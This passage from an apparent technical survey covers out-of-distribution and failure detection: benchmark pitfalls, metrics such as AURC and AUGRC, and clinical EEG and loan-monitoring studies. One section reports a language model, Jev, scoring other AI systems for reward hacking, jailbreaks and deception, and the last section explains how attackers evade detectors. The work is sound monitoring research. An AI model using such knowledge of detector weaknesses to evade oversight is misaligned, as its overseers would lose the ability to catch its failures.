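The MSP was best or nearly best when the true class was one of the classifier's known classes. The Mahalanobis score beat the MSP on some new classes but was much worse on unfamiliar varieties and new cameras. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. *ConfidNet*, a correctness head, beat the MSP on ordinary Camelyon17 slides and on slides from another hospital when the classifier was a convolutional network, but it lost this advantage on most other data. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still describes the MSP as a strong baseline, though one limited by overconfidence.

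The baseline in this conclusion can be either the plain MSP or the MSP after averaging the softmax over 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time (*Monte Carlo dropout*). Choosing between them can matter more than choosing a more elaborate method. For the transformer on ordinary Camelyon17 slides, the averaged version did better, with an AURC of 0.05 thousandths against 0.09 for the plain one. On slides from another hospital, the averaged version's AURC rose to 304 thousandths and the plain one's only to 62.5. A hospital that chose using its own test data would therefore have picked the version that did much worse on the other hospital's slides.

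### Large pretrained models

Networks pretrained on large, varied collections are often better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Zhang and colleagues compared three transformers of the same size on ImageNet. The one built on DINOv2, which learns features without labels, beat the one trained on ImageNet labels in every test. CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, was much better on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD ones.

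Detectors designed for CLIP have since improved. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several on four far-OOD sets for ImageNet. MCM, which is the MSP with a temperature suited to CLIP, had an average FPR95 of 42.6%. CSP, which adds text descriptions unrelated to ImageNet's classes so that OOD images have something else to match, had an average of 17.5%. Adding DCAC to CSP reduced this to 14.3%. DCAC stores features of recent uncertain images and lowers the confidence assigned to new images that resemble them.

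Results vary widely between foreign sets, which the averages don't show. OODD, which also learns from the images it receives, had an FPR95 of 2.2% on iNaturalist but 44.8% on Places, a set of scenes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found still larger differences when it tested CLIP detectors on 17 kinds of familiar data instead of only ImageNet. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one of them. Choosing the detector with the best average therefore gives little protection against such a failure on the hospital's own data.

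### Text classifiers built on language models

Language models can classify text from a written description of the task, which makes it easy to apply one classifier to many problems. But the classifier's confidence can be informative on some tasks and misleading on others. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on in-distribution text can improve out-of-distribution detection with LLaMA models.

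*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a language model trained to make calibrated decisions, as a detector of alignment failures in other AI systems. The table shows how well Jev's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Failure that Jev looks for | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's rules) | 84.6% |
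| Deception | 80.7% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 57.5% |
| Social bias | 35.5% |

On social bias, Jev's more confident decisions were wrong more often than its less confident ones, and all of the most confident tenth were wrong. A stricter confidence threshold would therefore have made the accepted decisions less accurate. The paper attributes this to the general question put to Jev, which does not describe what the social-bias labels measure, so Jev was in effect answering a different question.

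With each type of failure weighted equally, Jev was right on 72.4% of all items and 88.3% of the half on which it was more confident. This average makes the confidence look reliable, but it can hide types of failure for which the confidence is not. An operator of a moderation classifier therefore needs labelled examples of each kind of content, including content whose form has changed, such as text that switches between languages.

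### How the choice of data misleads

Even a perfect detector appears to make errors if the "foreign" set contains familiar classes. If a tenth of the images labelled as foreign are really familiar and typical of their class, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images and no truly foreign ones would have an FPR95 of 9.5%. A detector could get a lower figure only by rejecting familiar images for coming from a different collection. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places because they overlapped with familiar classes.

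Other flaws make detection look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues excluded a resized version of LSUN, a dataset of scene images, because its images contain obvious artefacts that a detector can recognise instead of the content. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the foreign training images and the foreign test images, so methods trained on outliers were tested partly on classes they had already seen.

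Many early papers also chose their settings using the foreign test images. OpenOOD v1.5 instead uses separate validation images from other classes. This still gives the methods an advantage they may not have in deployment. For ImageNet, the validation images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, while a hospital may have no foreign images for tuning at all.

Whether ODIN outperforms the plain MSP can depend on the details of the evaluation. ODIN raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image before computing the MSP. Two comparisons used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. On the six foreign sets of Hassan and colleagues, which include the resized LSUN images, ODIN had an AUROC of 95.2% and the MSP 91.3%. On OpenOOD's four far-OOD sets, ODIN had 88.0% and the MSP 90.7%. The networks and settings were not identical, so artefacts in the resized images may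 explain only part of the reversal.

A baseline can also look weak because of rounding. If one logit is more than about 17 above all the others, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds its softmax probability to exactly 1, and the MSP cannot rank these predictions against each other. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of a transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Any new score that avoids the softmax would seem to gain nine points over the 32-bit baseline, even if it ranked inputs no better than a correctly computed MSP.

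### Metrics that reward the wrong thing

AUROC can be misleading when comparing methods that change the classifier, because each classifier makes its own set of errors. Suppose a network makes 10 errors on 100 X-rays, and its confidence separates them from the correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. A second network makes the same errors plus 10 more, and gives the extra ones its lowest confidence. Its AUROC is about 0.90, although it is less accurate than the first network.

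The AURC includes accuracy, but its heavy weight on confident errors can produce the opposite mistake. Consider two systems that each classify ten images:

| | Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| System B | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

System A is more accurate than system B and ranks its predictions better, but B has the lower (better) AURC. One error at the top of A's ranking accounts for 0.293 of A's AURC of 0.303.

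Traub and colleagues propose the *AUGRC*, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, to avoid this. At each threshold, they divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted ones. Moving an error up by one place then always costs the same. With accuracy $a$, the area is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

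The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, either both are misclassified or only one is, and it has a higher confidence score than the correctly classified one. AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC does, and system A ranks ahead on it.

The same conflict occurs with real data. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared two scores from different training methods. The first method had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the second had the better AURC. This happened because the first method made a few very confident errors, among 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. Small differences in the AURC, including some in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, are therefore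 weak grounds for choosing a method.

The AUGRC is not always the better choice. A hospital that accepts only the most confident tenth of predictions should compare methods by their selective risk at 10% coverage, because errors among those predictions matter a great deal.

Neither area alone shows whether a better result comes from the score or the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 a convolutional network had an accuracy of 73.3% and an AUROC of 87.3%, while a transformer had 91.6% and 90.3%. By the formula, their AUGRCs are 0.061 and 0.011. If the transformer had only matched the convolutional network's AUROC, its AUGRC would still have been 0.013, so nearly all of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. This matters to someone choosing a whole system, but it is not evidence of a better detector. Comparing scores requires either computing them for the same classifier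 or subtracting the second term of the formula, which depends only on accuracy.

### When foreign inputs are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 80 of the 100 foreign inputs and also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Of its 575 alarms, only 80 are right, or 14%. (Some of the 495 may be images that the network mislabels, so not every false alarm is wasted.)

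This detector is good by benchmark standards. Its FPR95 is 20%, and only two of the ten ResNet-50 detectors that Wu and colleagues compared did better on far-OOD images. But reducing FPR95 from the MSP's 65% to the best detector's 16% would only raise the share of correct alarms from about 7% to about 15%.

Benchmark scores do not reveal this problem because AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common foreign inputs are. If half of the 10,000 inputs were foreign, the same detector would raise 4,250 alarms, and 94% of them would be correct. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, criticise an earlier benchmark for using equal amounts of foreign and familiar data, which they consider unrealistic.

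If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are foreign and a detector catches 80 of them, it can flag only 80 familiar inputs for half of its alarms to be right. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, and FPR95 doesn't measure performance at such a strict threshold. A hospital with few foreign images should compare how many of them each detector catches at the false-alarm rate its radiologists can handle.

Detectors that learn from the stream also work less well when foreign images are rare. The method of Wu and colleagues stores images whose entropy is higher than that of 95% of the training images. They tested it on shuffled mixtures of familiar and foreign images. If the entropy of new familiar images is distributed as it was in training, about 5% of them will exceed this threshold. In a stream of 10,000 images with 1% foreign, the method would store about 495 familiar images and at most 100 foreign ones,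 so most of the stored images would be familiar ones that are difficult to classify.

### Brain recordings from two hospitals

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, measured how much detection helps with a clinical task. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their main dataset, from Temple University Hospital, contains recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists had labelled normal or abnormal. Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on two-second segments.

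They then altered test segments to imitate technical problems, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes, so they knew exactly which segments had changed. They did not observe these problems in use. The table gives the AUROC for separating altered segments from the originals. The noise test is the 2026 method that turns an input into noise and checks whether the noise looks Gaussian.

| Change | MSP | Energy | Noise test |
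|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate of 125 Hz instead of 100 | 51.7% | 50.0% | 94.7% |
| Sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 | 38.3% | 45.1% | 98.9% |
| Two channels swapped | 54.9% | 49.4% | 75.4% |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6% | 39.1% | 94.2% |
| Slow waves below 2 Hz filtered out | 51.4% | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| Slow waves below 8 Hz filtered out | 44.6% | 68.4% | 87.2% |

The classifier's scores performed close to chance. As the sampling rate moved further from the correct one, the MSP even tended to rise above its usual level. The noise test worked much better, though it too had difficulty with the mildest filter. Bomatter and Gouk are two of the noise test's three authors, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

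Next, they let the classifier abstain. One rule used the noise test with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The other rejected segments whose recalibrated MSP was below 60%. They tested both rules on the original segments and on an equal mixture of originals and copies with the 200 Hz sampling rate.

| Rejection rule | Originals, coverage / accuracy | Mixture, coverage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 80.5% | 100% / 67.5% |
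| Noise test | 98.5% / 80.8% | 49.5% / 80.7% |
| MSP | 88.1% / 83.8% | 89.2% / 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% / 84.1% | 43.7% / 84.1% |

By these figures, the classifier was right on about 54.5% of the altered segments, which is close to guessing. The noise test accepted only about 0.5% of them, while the MSP rule accepted about 90%, a slightly higher share than it accepted of the originals. But the MSP was much better than the noise test at finding errors among the originals, so the two scores complement each other.

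Which score is more useful depends on how common the fault is. If only 1% of segments had the wrong sampling rate, accuracy would be about 83.5% with the MSP rule and 80.8% with the noise test, but the MSP rule would reject more segments. For this fault, a hospital can also do better than abstaining by checking the sampling rate directly and converting the recording.

On a second dataset, from Chung-Ang University Hospital in South Korea, filtering out fast waves did less harm to a classifier that diagnoses dementia. A detector that flags the filtered recordings may therefore reject segments that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

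The earlier studies found similar problems. In the mammogram study, tests on the classifier's outputs missed most scanner changes. In the study of AI-written clinical notes, a monitor flagged an update that many doctors welcomed.

### Loans, late labels and regulators

In finance, the main obstacle is the delay before true labels arrive. Solozobov reports typical delays of 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans, while suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. The betting monitor in the earlier example needs only about 23 labels to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 20%, but a lender might wait a year or more for the first one.

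Solozobov tested monitoring without labels on 1.37 million loans from 11 years of records at Lending Club, an American lender. The study was retrospective, so the loans' outcomes were already known. Four monitors tracked changes in the applicants' data, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. Solozobov then altered the data from some periods to imitate a harmful change. Altering the applicants' data raised the population stability index by up to 1.84 for the data and 0.92 for the scores, compared with the same period unaltered, both far above the usual alarm level of 0.2.

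A lender using a classifier on live applications can only compare new applications with old ones, because it has no unaltered copy of the current ones. New and old applications drift apart anyway. In the later years, this ordinary drift alone pushed the combined alarm to its highest level, so it could no longer signal an additional problem. Updating the reference data would reset the alarm, but it could also make a slow, harmful change look normal.

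Payment companies use partial substitutes for labels. According to Solozobov, Stripe treats early payment disputes as a sign that its fraud model is getting worse, and Adyen runs other models alongside the main one and watches for disagreement. Both systems are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge how many failures they miss.

In 2011, American banking regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance that called on banks to monitor their models continually and compare the outputs with actual outcomes. The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring of high-risk systems. Solozobov points out that neither specifies how to monitor a model while the outcomes are still unknown. Monitoring inputs alone is not enough, because it misses any change in which similar applicants start to repay less often. A lender can get feedback sooner by tracking early signs such as missed payments, but it has to check that these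 still predict default.

### Inputs chosen to evade detection

The detection rates above are averages over inputs that were not chosen to evade the detector. A detector that catches 99% of a benchmark's out-of-distribution images may catch none of an attacker's, because the attacker can select images that resemble the 1% the detector missed.

Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work to warn that adversarial attacks can easily compromise existing OOD detectors. The 2023 work also found that adding a detector gives an attacker more to target. The benchmark's AUROC and FPR95 are measured on a fixed set of images, so they give no upper bound on the damage an attack could do.

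Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. An attacker who learns from each rejection can do better.

Statistical guarantees do not solve the detection problem. Conformal p-values do not limit how many out-of-distribution inputs go undetected, and bounds on selective risk no longer hold when someone deliberately chooses inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

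A test on known attacks is weak evidence of how a detector will perform against an adversary, because people who know how the detector responds can write new attacks. Jev's AUROC of 84.6% on jailbreaks describes its confidence on existing examples. To estimate performance against an adversary, testers have to try to defeat the particular detector and repeat the test whenever the detector or the attackers' knowledge changes.
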